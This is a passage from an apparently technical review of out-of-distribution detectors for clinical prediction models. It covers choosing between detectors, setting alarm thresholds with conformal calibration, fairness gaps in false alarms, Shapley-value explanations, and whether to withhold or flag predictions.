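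The safest settings are ones developers can choose without OOD data. For example, they can choose the number of directions in PPCA by checking how well the model fits ID patients left out of its training. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues say the threshold should come from ID data or separate OOD data, and should stay the same for every test group.

### Combining the test groups

Zadorozhny and colleagues left open how to choose between detectors that do well on different groups. Suppose two detectors, C and D, have these results, with the miss rates calculated from the AUROCs on the assumption that all scores are normal with equal spread:

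| | Ventilated patients | Wrong units | New disease | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, AUROC | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| D, AUROC | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| C, miss rate at 5% false alarms | 5% | 16% | 89% | 36% | 89% |
| D, miss rate at 5% false alarms | 49% | 59% | 68% | 59% | 68% |

C has the better mean and D the better worst case, a pattern that also occurs with real detectors. On the near-OOD tests of Gutbrod and colleagues, ViM has a slightly higher mean AUROC than Residual (0.81 versus 0.80) but a lower AUROC on its worst benchmark (0.63 versus 0.66). In the CT tests of Vasiliuk and colleagues, SVD and G-ODIN both average 0.83, but SVD scores 0.58 on its worst shift and G-ODIN scores 0.72.

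#### Means

A mean lets a gain on any group offset an equal loss on any other. It also depends on how many groups of each kind the test data happens to include. For example, a detector with AUROCs of 0.99 on five kinds of wrong body part and 0.60 on a new disease averages 0.93. Krumpl and colleagues average within each category first and then across categories, which would give 0.80 here. This is better, but weighting the categories equally still treats them as equally important.

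#### The worst case

Choosing by the worst case makes sense if the hospital doesn't know which shift will occur and a failure on any of them would be unacceptable. But the lowest score often belongs to the smallest group, so a group of four patients could decide the comparison by chance. If a detector's true AUROC is 0.80 on ten groups and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the lowest of the ten estimates will average about 0.72. The rule also ignores every group except the worst, so it ranks D above C even though D misses half of the ventilated patients and C misses only one in 20.

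#### Weights by harm

A hospital can weight each group by how often it expects such patients and how much harm a miss would do. If the new disease has weight w and the other two groups share the rest equally, D's weighted AUROC is higher than C's once w exceeds 40%. If the hospital weights miss rates instead, D is better only when w exceeds about two-thirds. C's advantage looks small in AUROC because AUROC barely differs between a miss rate of 5% and one of 16%. Miss rates are the right thing to weight, since missed patients are the ones harmed.

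Nobody knows the weights precisely, but developers can ask doctors for a plausible range and check whether the choice of detector changes within it. If D is the best choice only when the new disease gets over two-thirds of the weight, and no doctor would give that disease more than half, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. EPD does some of this weighting automatically, though it still requires the frequency of each group.

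#### Minimum requirements

Good results elsewhere should not make up for some failures. The hospital might require that a detector miss at most 20% of ventilated patients and at most 75% of patients with a new disease. Detector C misses too many patients with the new disease, and D misses too many ventilated patients. A developer who compared detectors only by their mean or worst-case score would still have adopted one of these two.

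The upper end of the miss rate's confidence interval should meet the requirement, not just the measured rate. This sets a minimum size for a test group. Even if a detector catches every patient, the group must have at least 17 patients to show with a 95% interval that the true miss rate is below 20%.

When no single detector meets the requirements, a developer can try running two together. Suppose the hospital sets C and D to a 2.5% false-alarm rate each and flags a patient if either detector flags them. The combined false-alarm rate can't exceed 5%. The pair can't miss more patients than the better detector does at its new threshold, so its miss rates are at most 9% for ventilated patients, 24% for wrong units and 78% for the new disease. If the two detectors miss patients independently, the rates fall to 6%, 17% and 73%, which would satisfy both of the hospital's requirements. The developer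 has to test the pair to find out whether it meets them, because detectors that measure similar things tend to miss the same people.

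## Where should the alarm threshold be set, and who is wrongly flagged?

After picking a detector, a hospital has to choose its threshold, which determines how many alarms staff receive and how many OOD cases the detector misses. Three rules for choosing the threshold are common, and they can give very different values for the same detector.

### Three rules for one detector

The simplest rule sets the threshold at a percentile of the scores of ID cases. At the 95th percentile, about 5% of ID cases set off a false alarm. To apply the rule, developers need only ID cases that the detector was not trained on, but the rule doesn't account for how many OOD cases the detector misses.

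The second rule picks the threshold that maximizes Youden's J, which the review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* defines as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For a detector, this is the share of OOD cases caught minus the false-alarm rate. To apply this rule, developers need labelled OOD cases as well as ID ones.

The third rule minimizes the expected cost per patient,

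cost(λ) = π · c<sub>miss</sub> · m(λ) + (1 − π) · c<sub>alarm</sub> · a(λ),

where π is the share of patients who are OOD, m(λ) and a(λ) are the miss rate and false-alarm rate at threshold λ, and the two c's are the costs of a miss and a false alarm. Developers need everything that Youden's J requires, plus an estimate of π and a judgement about the costs.

Detector A from the previous section gives ID patients scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and OOD patients scores with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Suppose 1% of patients are OOD and a miss does as much harm as 20 false alarms.

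| Rule | Threshold | False-alarm rate | OOD cases caught | Alarms per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of ID scores | 1.64 | 5% | 57% | 55 |
| Youden's J | 1.24 | 11% | 65% | 113 |
| Minimum expected cost | 2.14 | 1.6% | 47% | 21 |

Youden's J leads to so many alarms because it weights the false alarm rate and the miss rate equally, even when OOD patients are rare. If 1% of 1,000 patients are OOD, a one-point increase in the false alarm rate affects about ten patients, while a one-point increase in the miss rate affects 0.1 patients on average. Maximizing J therefore treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which few hospitals would choose deliberately.

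The threshold that maximizes Youden's J also depends on which OOD cases the developers happened to label. For an easier group of OOD cases, whose scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold would be 2.0 and the false-alarm rate would be 2.3%.

The percentile rule is the sensible default, because hospitals rarely know the share of OOD cases or have labelled examples of every kind they will meet. But the usual 5% false-alarm rate is only a convention. Vasiliuk and colleagues say they keep 95% of ID cases because OOD cases are rare, but that is equally a reason to keep 99%. Under the cost formula, a 5% false-alarm rate is the best choice for detector A with 1% OOD only if a miss is about 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

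### A threshold with a guarantee

A percentile from a few hundred cases is only an estimate. Conformal calibration, a method for turning any score into a test with a known error rate, accounts for the limited number of cases. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse it for outlier detection. With 400 ID calibration cases and a target of 5%, it works like this:

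1. Score 400 ID cases that played no part in training.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Flag a new case if its score is above the 381st.

The threshold is the 381st score because the 400 sorted scores leave 401 places where a new score could fall, and a new ID case is equally likely to fall in any of them. Twenty of these places are above the 381st score, so the chance of a false alarm is 20/401, or just under 5%. This holds for any detector as long as ties between scores are rare, but it doesn't limit how many OOD cases the detector misses.

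The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 400 cases that a hospital might have drawn. Each hospital has only one set, so its threshold will be somewhat too high or too low. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the actual false-alarm rate, which here is Beta(20, 381). The middle 95% of this distribution runs from roughly 3% to 7%, and about 47% of hospitals using this method would have a rate above 5%.

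More calibration cases narrow the range, to about 4% to 6% with 1,600 cases. The relative error tends to be larger for a lower target, because fewer scores determine the threshold. With 400 cases and a target of 1%, the actual rate could easily be from 0.3% to 2.2%.

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) objects that a guarantee on average does not protect a hospital whose calibration cases happen to set the threshold too low. One remedy is to raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate is at most 5% with a chosen probability, and *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a search procedure for doing so. For 90% confidence with 400 cases, the hospital would flag only scores above the 386th lowest. The false-alarm rate would then average 3.7%, and detector A would catch 54% of OOD cases instead of 57%. That loss seems acceptable if staff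 have been promised a limit on alarms.

#### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that new ID cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the combined cases is equally likely. This fails if the calibration cases were also in the training data, because the detector will give them unusually low scores and the threshold will be too low. It also fails if the hospital's ordinary patients change. For example, if their scores for detector A rose by 0.3 standard deviations as the population aged, the false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 9%. Updating the downstream model can have a similar effect on a post-hoc detector.

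Repeated records from the same patient are a less obvious problem. The Amsterdam data have 3.7 rows per patient, so 400 rows might come from only 108 people. The actual false-alarm rate would then vary over a wider range than the 3% to 7% calculated for 400 independent cases.

A threshold can transfer badly to new data, as Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) show in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*. They tested algorithms that mark unusual voxels, the small cubes that make up an MRI scan. They set each algorithm's threshold on 92 scans from patients with tumours, strokes and other lesions, then applied it to three collections of healthy brains. The share of healthy voxels wrongly marked differed greatly between the collections. It was generally highest on scans from older, weaker 1.5-tesla machines, which were scarce in the training data, and lowest on the collection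 that most resembled that data. They chose the thresholds to outline lesions well and did not test conformal calibration, but a conformal threshold would be just as vulnerable to a change of scanner.

OOD cases hidden among the calibration cases usually push the false-alarm rate down. Suppose eight of the 400 are OOD and all eight have very high scores. Only 11 of the 19 scores above the threshold then belong to ID cases, and the false-alarm rate falls to about 3%. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports this pattern in its experiments, but warns that the rate can exceed the target if outliers tend to score lower than ID cases. The higher threshold that reduces false alarms also lets more OOD cases through.

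### How many alarms are right?

Staff care about how many of the alarms they see are worth acting on, which the false-alarm rate does not show directly. If 1% of 1,000 patients are OOD, detector A catches about six of those ten at a 5% false-alarm rate. It also flags about 50 of the 990 ID patients, so about six of its roughly 55 alarms are right.

| Share of patients who are OOD | Right alarms per 1,000 patients | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
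|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 50 | 1% |
| 1% | 6 | 50 | 10% |
| 5% | 29 | 48 | 38% |
| 10% | 57 | 45 | 56% |
| 30% | 171 | 35 | 83% |

Every row of the table uses the same detector. A hospital using a model on the patients it was built for is probably near the top, while one that has just started sending it scans from a new machine could be near the bottom. After months in which 90% of alarms are false, staff may have stopped reading them by the time the new machine arrives.

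At a false-alarm rate of 1%, detector A still catches 44% of OOD patients. If 1% of patients are OOD, staff would get about 14 alarms per 1,000 patients, of which four or five would be correct. Lowering the rate to 1% would spare them 40 false alarms and lead to about one more missed OOD patient.

A hospital that checks records in batches could try to limit the share of flags that are false directly. Bates and colleagues give each new case a p-value of (r + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases and r is how many of them score at least as high as the new case. They then use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of all m new cases, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the k cases with the smallest p-values. They proved that the share of flags that are false then averages no more than α.

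For rare OOD cases, the procedure needs far more calibration data than most hospitals would expect. With 400 calibration cases, no p-value can be below 1/401, or about 0.0025. With 1,000 patients and α at 10%, the procedure therefore flags either at least 25 patients or nobody. If only ten are OOD, it will usually flag nobody. Flagging as few as five would take about 2,000 calibration cases. The 10% limit on the share of false flags also holds only on average, though *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the actual share that hold for every cut-off at once.

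A hospital may raise too many false alarms if it pools patients' p-values to test whether its patients as a whole have changed. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that these p-values depend on one another because they are all calculated from the same calibration set. An unlucky set shifts all of them in the same direction. Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling p-values, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that when the method is set to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, the true rate is 20.5% in large samples with three times as many new cases as calibration cases. They also provide a correction.

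### The price of adding detectors

A hospital might run several detectors and flag a patient if any of them raises an alarm, but each detector adds its own false alarms. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* (Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray system that computes four scores: the model's highest probability, the average entropy of its 15 outputs, the energy and a Mahalanobis distance. Each score has a threshold set to flag 5% of 400 in-distribution images, and the system flags an image if any score crosses its threshold.

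If the four scores never flagged the same ID image, the false-alarm rate would be 20%. If they were independent, it would be 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 18.5%. If they always flagged the same images, it would stay at 5%. The reported rate is lower than all three, at 3.5% (14 of 400 ID images).

The four scores together flagged only 14 of the 400 ID test images, a rate below 5% that is possible by chance but deserves a closer look. Almughamisi and colleagues drew both the calibration images and the test images from a validation set of 1,506 images, and they do not state that the two samples were separate. Two random samples of 400 from this set would share about 106 images. The samples cannot have been identical if the thresholds were set as described, because each score alone would then have flagged about 20 images, and the four together at least as many. If the samples were completely separate,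 a single score would still flag about 20 test images on average, so a total of 14 suggests that the four scores flag many of the same images and that the sample was somewhat lucky. Such overlap is plausible because three of the scores come from the same 15 outputs.

The team had also used the validation set to decide when to stop training. A separate test set of 3,010 images was available, and running the detector on it would have given a cleaner estimate.

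The system flagged all 400 limb X-rays, which are far-OOD. The Mahalanobis distance alone could catch 95% of them while flagging under 2% of the ID images, so the other three scores could add little on this test. They might be more useful on chest X-rays that show an unfamiliar disease, but the system was not tested on any such images.

Alarms also look more reliable when a large share of the test images are OOD. Almughamisi and colleagues report that 97% of flags were right in a test where half of the images were OOD. If only 1% were OOD and the false-alarm and miss rates stayed the same, 22% of flags would be right. If the false-alarm rate were 18.5%, still with 1% OOD, 5% of flags would be right.

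Dividing the 5% target equally among the four detectors, as in the earlier example with detectors C and D, would give each 1.25%. Detector A catches 57% of OOD cases at 5% but only 45% at 1.25%, so the combination is worthwhile only if the other three make up the difference.

Calibrating the four scores together as a single detector wastes less of the allowed false-alarm rate. The developer converts each score into a percentile among one set of ID cases, takes the highest percentile as the new novelty score, and sets its threshold on a second set of ID cases. The conformal guarantee then applies to the combined alarm. If the four scores mostly flag the same images, each can stay close to its original threshold.

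### An average that hides a group

A false-alarm rate of 5% is an average over all ordinary patients, so some groups may be flagged more often than others. In the Amsterdam discharge task, 4.9% of patients died or returned to intensive care. If a detector wrongly flagged 24% of these patients and 4% of everybody else, its overall false-alarm rate would be about 5% (0.049 × 24% + 0.951 × 4%).

At these rates, the detector would flag 12 of the 49 patients who die or return and 38 of the other 951 among 1,000 ID patients. If the hospital withholds predictions for flagged patients, nearly a quarter of the patients the model is meant to find will get no prediction. The rates are invented because Zadorozhny and colleagues give no false-alarm rates by outcome, but they advise developers to monitor the scores of under-represented classes when comparing density models.

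A density-based detector tends to give patients in small groups high novelty scores even when it works as designed. Suppose 5% of patients form a group well separated from the other 95% on a single measurement, which has the same spread in both groups. The density at the centre of the small group is 19 times lower than at the centre of the large one, so a patient at the centre of the small group gets the same novelty score as a patient in the large group who is 2.4 standard deviations from that group's average.

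The same arithmetic applies to any minority whose records or images look different. The survey *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) says that anomaly detection is particularly difficult to make fair because belonging to a minority and being an outlier can be highly correlated. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024), which studied photographs of faces, conjectures that the unfairness has four causes: some groups are small, some groups' images are harder to compress, irrelevant features vary more within some groups, and group labels contain errors.

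Collecting more data from a group helps, but may not be enough to close the performance gap between groups. *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* used three large chest X-ray collections to test detectors that learn what normal images look like. Performance within a group rose linearly with its share of the training data, but gaps remained when the groups were equally represented. These gaps were larger for people who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group.

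#### Evidence of unequal flagging

The most direct evidence comes from Frotscher and colleagues, who tested algorithms on scans of healthy brains. Every algorithm wrongly marked more voxels in older people than in younger ones, and more in men than in women. They attribute the age effect to normal changes in the ageing brain. The algorithms that found lesions best were among the least biased, so a hospital might be able to reduce these gaps without losing accuracy. However, these algorithms mark parts of a scan, and nobody has shown that detectors that reject whole scans have gaps of the same size.

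Disease classifiers can have similar AUROCs across patient groups but different false-positive rates. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared patient groups across 133 classifiers. At one hospital, false-positive rates differed significantly between race groups in 107 models, with a median gap of 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. At another, they differed significantly in 54 models, with a median gap of six. Within each hospital, the models ranked images about equally well for the different groups, and the gap appeared only when the same threshold was applied to all of them.

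An OOD detector could behave the same way. If one group's ID and OOD patients both score 1.04 standard deviations higher on detector A than their counterparts outside the group, the AUROC within that group is still 0.81. But the threshold that flags 4% of other ID patients flags 24% of the group's ID patients.

A gap in false alarms between patient groups may come from the test set rather than from the detector or its training. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* swapped the training data between two collections and found that the differences between groups largely stayed the same, which suggests that they came from the make-up of the test sets. One group in a hospital's test set may be older or sicker than another, so developers should compare patients of similar age and illness before attributing the gap to the detector or its training.

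### Should each group have its own threshold?

Frotscher and colleagues suggest setting separate thresholds for different groups. In the example with detector A, raising the threshold by 1.04 for the high-scoring group would lower its false-alarm rate from 24% to 4%. The share of its OOD members caught would fall from 74% to 55%, the same as for everyone else. If the group's OOD members score no higher than those outside the group, the share caught would instead fall from 55% to 35%, well below the rate for everyone else. Developers therefore need OOD test cases from the group, as well as ID ones, to tell whether a separate threshold would miss too many of its OOD members.

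Small groups often have too few cases to calibrate their own threshold precisely. A group that makes up 5% of patients supplies about 20 of 400 calibration cases. The conformal rule would then flag only members who score higher than all 20, and the actual false-alarm rate could be from 0.1% to 17%. With fewer than 19 cases, the rule can't flag anybody. To calibrate this group as precisely as the whole population, the hospital would need 8,000 ID cases in total.

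Separate thresholds can also suppress alarms that the hospital wants. If the hospital sets a new scanner's threshold from that scanner's own images, only 5% of them will be flagged, however badly the downstream model handles them. A group should get its own threshold only if it belongs in the training population and the developers have checked that the model predicts well for it. If the model predicts worse for patients over 80, frequent alarms about them may be justified, and a higher threshold would hide a weakness that retraining might fix.

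Separate thresholds for outcome classes have the same problem as separate densities, because nobody knows the outcome when the detector runs. The hospital can only calculate afterwards what share of the patients who died or returned to intensive care the detector had flagged. If that share is far above 5%, the remaining options are to choose a detector with a smaller gap, accept fewer alarms overall, or keep showing the prediction alongside the warning.

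## Can clinicians see why a case was flagged, and soon enough?

A doctor who learns only that a patient's record is unusual has to search its features for the reason, and each record in the Amsterdam discharge data has 56. The reason matters because the doctor needs to correct a mistyped weight but use their own judgement for an unfamiliar illness. Zadorozhny and colleagues therefore advise developers to compare how well they can explain each detector's scores and how long the explanations take.

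### Dividing a novelty score among the features

An autoencoder can rebuild a normal feature as badly as an abnormal one, so the obvious explanation for a flag, a list of the features it rebuilt worst, can point to the wrong feature. The simple autoencoder in the earlier blood pressure example stores only the average of the two pressures, measured in standard deviations from their means. If a patient's pressure is 180/75, the systolic pressure is four standard deviations above its mean and the diastolic pressure is at its mean. The autoencoder rebuilds them as 150/95, so both are off by two standard deviations and the list ranks them equally.

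Shapley values blame only the systolic pressure, and developers can calculate them for any detector. They come from game theory, where they can divide a group's payment among the players according to what each contributed, as *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (2026) explains. Here the players are the features and the payment is the novelty score. Start with every feature at its training average, replace the averages one at a time with the patient's real values, and note how much the score changes at each step. The changes can depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

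φ<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>T</sub> [|T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p!] · (v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)).

Here p is the number of features, T runs over every set of features that excludes feature j, and v(T) is the score when only the features in T have their real values. For a blood pressure of 180/75, the autoencoder's squared error is 2² + 2² = 8. Whichever value is entered first, the systolic value adds 8 and the diastolic value adds nothing.

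The patient with a pressure of 135/65 had a Mahalanobis score of 10. Either value alone gives a score of 2.8, so the first value entered gets 2.8 and the second gets the remaining 7.2. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 5. A doctor who sees "systolic 5, diastolic 5" might conclude that both readings are abnormal, when only their combination is unusual.

Using averages for the missing values is one of several ways to define v(T). *Explanation Shift* (2022) averages the model's output over the values that the unknown features tend to take given the known ones, and *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) proposes a definition specifically for anomaly scores. Two programs can therefore produce different explanations of the same score if they define v(T) differently.

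### Two tests of an explanation

Zadorozhny and colleagues propose two tests, both using SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values. The first checks whether the explanation identifies a difference that the developers already know about:

1. Split the patients on one feature. For example, train the detector only on patients with heart rates below 100.
2. Score the patients with heart rates of 100 or more.
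3. Use SHAP to rank the features behind each of these scores.
4. Add up the importance of heart rate over all these patients, and compare the totals between detectors.

Suppose the training patients' heart rates average 80 with a standard deviation of 10. A new patient has a heart rate of 110, a sodium level 2.5 standard deviations from average, and no other unusual values. If the features are uncorrelated, a Mahalanobis detector gives heart rate 3² = 9 points and sodium 2.5² = 6.25, so it correctly ranks heart rate first.

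A sound detector can fail this test when several features measure nearly the same thing. Suppose the patient's maximum heart rate is added as a feature, and it is also three standard deviations high and has a correlation of 0.9 with the mean heart rate. The two heart-rate features then get 9/1.9 = 4.7 points each, and sodium ranks first. The detector has hardly changed, since the patient's total score rises only from 15.3 to 15.7. Zadorozhny and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The Amsterdam data have only one heart-rate feature but three for temperature, so a split on temperature would be more exposed to it. Developers can add up the points for related features before ranking, which gives heart rate 9.5 points and puts it back in first place.

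Correlation can also make an explanation point to the wrong measurement. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) studied pairs of sensors in which only the second gave abnormal data. In some cases where the readings were dependent, a test based on Shapley values wrongly identified the first sensor as abnormal, and the probability of this error approached one as the anomaly grew. Using a single fixed term of the Shapley formula instead kept the error reasonably rare. Their results are for classifiers, so they don't show how often novelty scores have this problem. With a Mahalanobis detector on two features, the value further from its average always gets more points, but this isn't guaranteed with 56 features.

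Passing the first test is also weak evidence by itself. A detector that used only heart rate would pass a heart-rate split, so developers should repeat the test with several unrelated features.

For the second test, developers score ID test patients and show doctors the highest-scoring ones, along with the features that contributed most to each score and those features' usual values. The doctors judge whether the features make clinical sense and whether each patient belongs in the ID group at all. They might find a patient who should have been excluded, or a detector whose scores depend mainly on how often staff took a measurement. People are good at finding reasons for any list they are given, so it would be sensible to mix in some lists of randomly chosen features and see whether the doctors can tell the difference. Zadorozhny and colleagues report no results from either test, so we can't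 tell from their paper which of the six detectors gives the best explanations.

### Heat maps for images

A single pixel means little to a doctor, so developers usually explain an image with a heat map. For a segmentation model, they can colour each pixel by the entropy of its predicted probability, or by how much several models' predictions for it differ. The bright areas show where the outline is uncertain, but not why.

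*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) warns that these maps often reflect gaps in the training data, which doctors may mistake for signs of a medically difficult case. A blurred tumour edge and an unfamiliar implant can look equally bright on the map, although only the implant is a reason to doubt that the model suits the patient. *Who Is the Surgeon Now* (2026) reports that saliency maps, which mark the areas that most influenced a model's output, can look convincing even when the model relies on something irrelevant to the diagnosis.

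A heat map can also show little uncertainty when the model is badly wrong. *PolypSAM-Open* (2026) describes a model for outlining bowel polyps that drew neat outlines when shown surgical instruments, so nothing in the outlines would have warned the doctor. The model's novelty score did worse than guessing on these images, with an AUROC of 0.43. A change of scanner is also hard to show on a heat map, because it may affect every pixel slightly.

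*Concept-based Explanations for Out-Of-Distribution Detectors* (2022) explains a flag by scoring how strongly the image shows each of a set of learned visual concepts, then comparing each score with its average for images that the detector correctly accepted. This might help doctors see that a ruler or stripes in the image caused the flag, if they can recognise what the learned concepts represent.

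### How long an explanation takes

Calculating exact Shapley values for 56 features directly from the formula would mean scoring 2<sup>56</sup> combinations, about 72 quadrillion. SHAP estimates them from far fewer, but it still has to run the detector many times. Zadorozhny and colleagues measured these average times for one patient:

| Detector | Scoring, seconds | Explanation, seconds |
|---|---|---|
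| Autoencoder | 0.0006 | 1.76 |
| PPCA | 0.0016 | 1.75 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 0.0041 | 68.1 |
| DUE | 0.0293 | 45.7 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.0781 | 24.0 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.1367 | 34.2 |

The autoencoder and PPCA are faster than the other methods at both scoring and explaining cases, but the size of the advantage varies much more than the paper's description of almost 30 times suggests. For explanations, it ranges from about 14 times over the flow to 39 times over Local Outlier Factor. For scoring, PPCA is only 2.6 times faster than Local Outlier Factor, while the autoencoder is over 200 times faster than the variational autoencoder. Scoring speed is also a poor guide to explanation speed, since Local Outlier Factor was third fastest at scoring but slowest at explaining.

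These are processor times from 2021, measured on hardware that the paper does not name, and the explanation times are averages of only five runs. A hospital should measure the wait on its own computers.

Whether a minute is too long for an explanation depends on the task. A doctor considers discharge perhaps once a day, so a hospital can prepare the explanations before the morning round. Hourly predictions leave less time. If a hospital scores 1,000 patients an hour and explains the 200 it flags, Local Outlier Factor would need 3.8 hours of processor time every hour, the flow 1.3 hours and the autoencoder six minutes.

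For some detectors, there is no need to estimate the Shapley values at all. If missing features take their training averages, the exact Shapley value of feature j for a Mahalanobis detector is

φ<sub>j</sub> = d<sub>j</sub> · (Σ<sup>−1</sup>d)<sub>j</sub>, with d = x − μ.

For 135/65, this gives 5 for each pressure, as before. PPCA uses half this expression, with its own covariance matrix C in place of Σ. With 56 features, either calculation should take well under a millisecond.

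Other detectors need a general method. TreeSHAP is efficient but works only for models built from decision trees, and none of these six detectors is built that way. *ShapleyOG* (2026) presents a newer fast estimator and reports errors on datasets with up to 111 features. Developers would still have to check its speed and accuracy on their own detector's scores.

### Withhold, warn or review?

A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." A hospital can change this by withholding a flagged patient's prediction, showing it with a warning, or sending the case to someone for review.

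#### Withholding the prediction

COMPOSER, a sepsis model, withholds its predictions for unfamiliar records and labels them "indeterminate". Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues tested it on data from 515,720 patients in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (2021). COMPOSER withheld roughly 20% of predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for those with it. At a second hospital, it raised 78% to 85% fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network, but the two models differed in other ways, so withholding predictions may not explain the whole reduction.

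Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest separating cases with many missing values from the rest, so that the message can recommend a specific step, such as ordering more laboratory tests. At a minimum, the screen should show clearly that there is no prediction, because a doctor could take a blank space to mean low risk.

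Two emergency departments later used COMPOSER on real patients. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, report that 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital after COMPOSER was introduced, compared with an expected 11.4%. Nurses responded to over half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. But this was a before-and-after study of the whole system, and the alerts were for sepsis, so it doesn't show what staff did about indeterminate cases or whether withholding predictions for them saved anyone.

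Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, isolated the effect of withholding in a simulation. They combined emergency doctors' recorded decisions with rules for when a doctor would accept a model's prediction, and tried three ways of hiding predictions that looked wrong or uncertain. These are the AUROCs of the final decisions with a realistic model:

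| Task and hospital | Doctor alone | All predictions shown | Unreliable ones hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.78 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.89 to 0.92 |

Hiding predictions helped with discharge, where the doctors were better than the model, but hurt with triage, where the model was better. The simulated doctors accepted predictions only when these made the patient look sicker, so results with real doctors could differ. Brown and colleagues warn that people who get used to the system hiding bad predictions may trust the remaining ones too much.

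#### Showing a warning

The most direct study of novelty warnings is small and old. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed mock-ups of a pneumonia detector to four radiologists and four other physicians. Some of the X-rays looked like children's, and half of these carried a warning that they were unlike the training data. All four non-radiologists wanted such warnings in future, but only one radiologist did. Four participants said they disregarded the model's suggestion because of the warning, while another called the warning "more of a nuisance than anything."

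Each participant saw the warning on only two X-rays, one where the model was right and one where it was wrong, so the study can't show whether the warning improved decisions. A follow-up with 33 radiologists tested warnings about very high or low confidence and found no significant effect on accuracy. The X-rays may have been too easy, since the radiologists correctly read an average of seven of the eight relevant ones before they saw the model's output.

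Adding an explanation may not help much. Radensky and colleagues also tried a longer warning with examples of typical training images, which participants generally found unhelpful. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which clinicians' accuracy fell from 73% to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a biased model. With explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement.

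Newer studies mostly measure opinions. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), 42 nurses reacted negatively to a simple display of uncertainty, and one asked to see the factors behind the output. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports that nine physicians trusted a model's outlines more when they also saw its uncertainty (3.8 out of 5, up from 3.2) and reviewed them faster (39 seconds, down from 45). Higher trust and faster review don't show that the physicians caught more errors, and trusting a wrong outline more would be harmful.

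The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two studies in which clinicians were told how certain a model was. In one, this information improved their performance overall, but they did worse when the model appeared highly certain. In the other, explanations of low-certainty recommendations helped experts but not other users. A hospital therefore has little reason to assume that a warning will improve its doctors' decisions.

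#### Sending the case for review

Review makes sense when the reviewer is likely to outperform the model. *Assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* found that doctors did better than a model on cases where its certainty was low, so handing some cases to doctors improved the combined result. The best number to hand over depended on how good the doctors were.

A second program can do part of the checking. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes a system that grades confidence in another model's reading of a CT scan and suggests what to do next. In tests on over 2,900 scans, it failed to detect that the other model was wrong in 4% of cases. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a newer version of COMPOSER, in which a language model considers alternative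 diagnoses when the sepsis risk falls in an uncertain range. COMPOSER still rejects unfamiliar records, and somebody at the hospital has to decide what to do with them.

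## What should be shown before the detector is used on patients?

Researchers have tested most detectors only on research datasets, using cases they chose as familiar or unfamiliar. A hospital needs to know whether a detector will warn about bad outputs from its own model on its own patients. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, a June 2026 preprint by Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, came closer to testing this than most studies. It covers a model that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston was already using to outline the liver on CT scans.

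### Six detectors on a working liver model

The model combines the outlines from five copies of a segmentation network, each trained on a different four-fifths of the same 2,840 scans. In an earlier evaluation, its outlines had an average Dice coefficient of 0.97.

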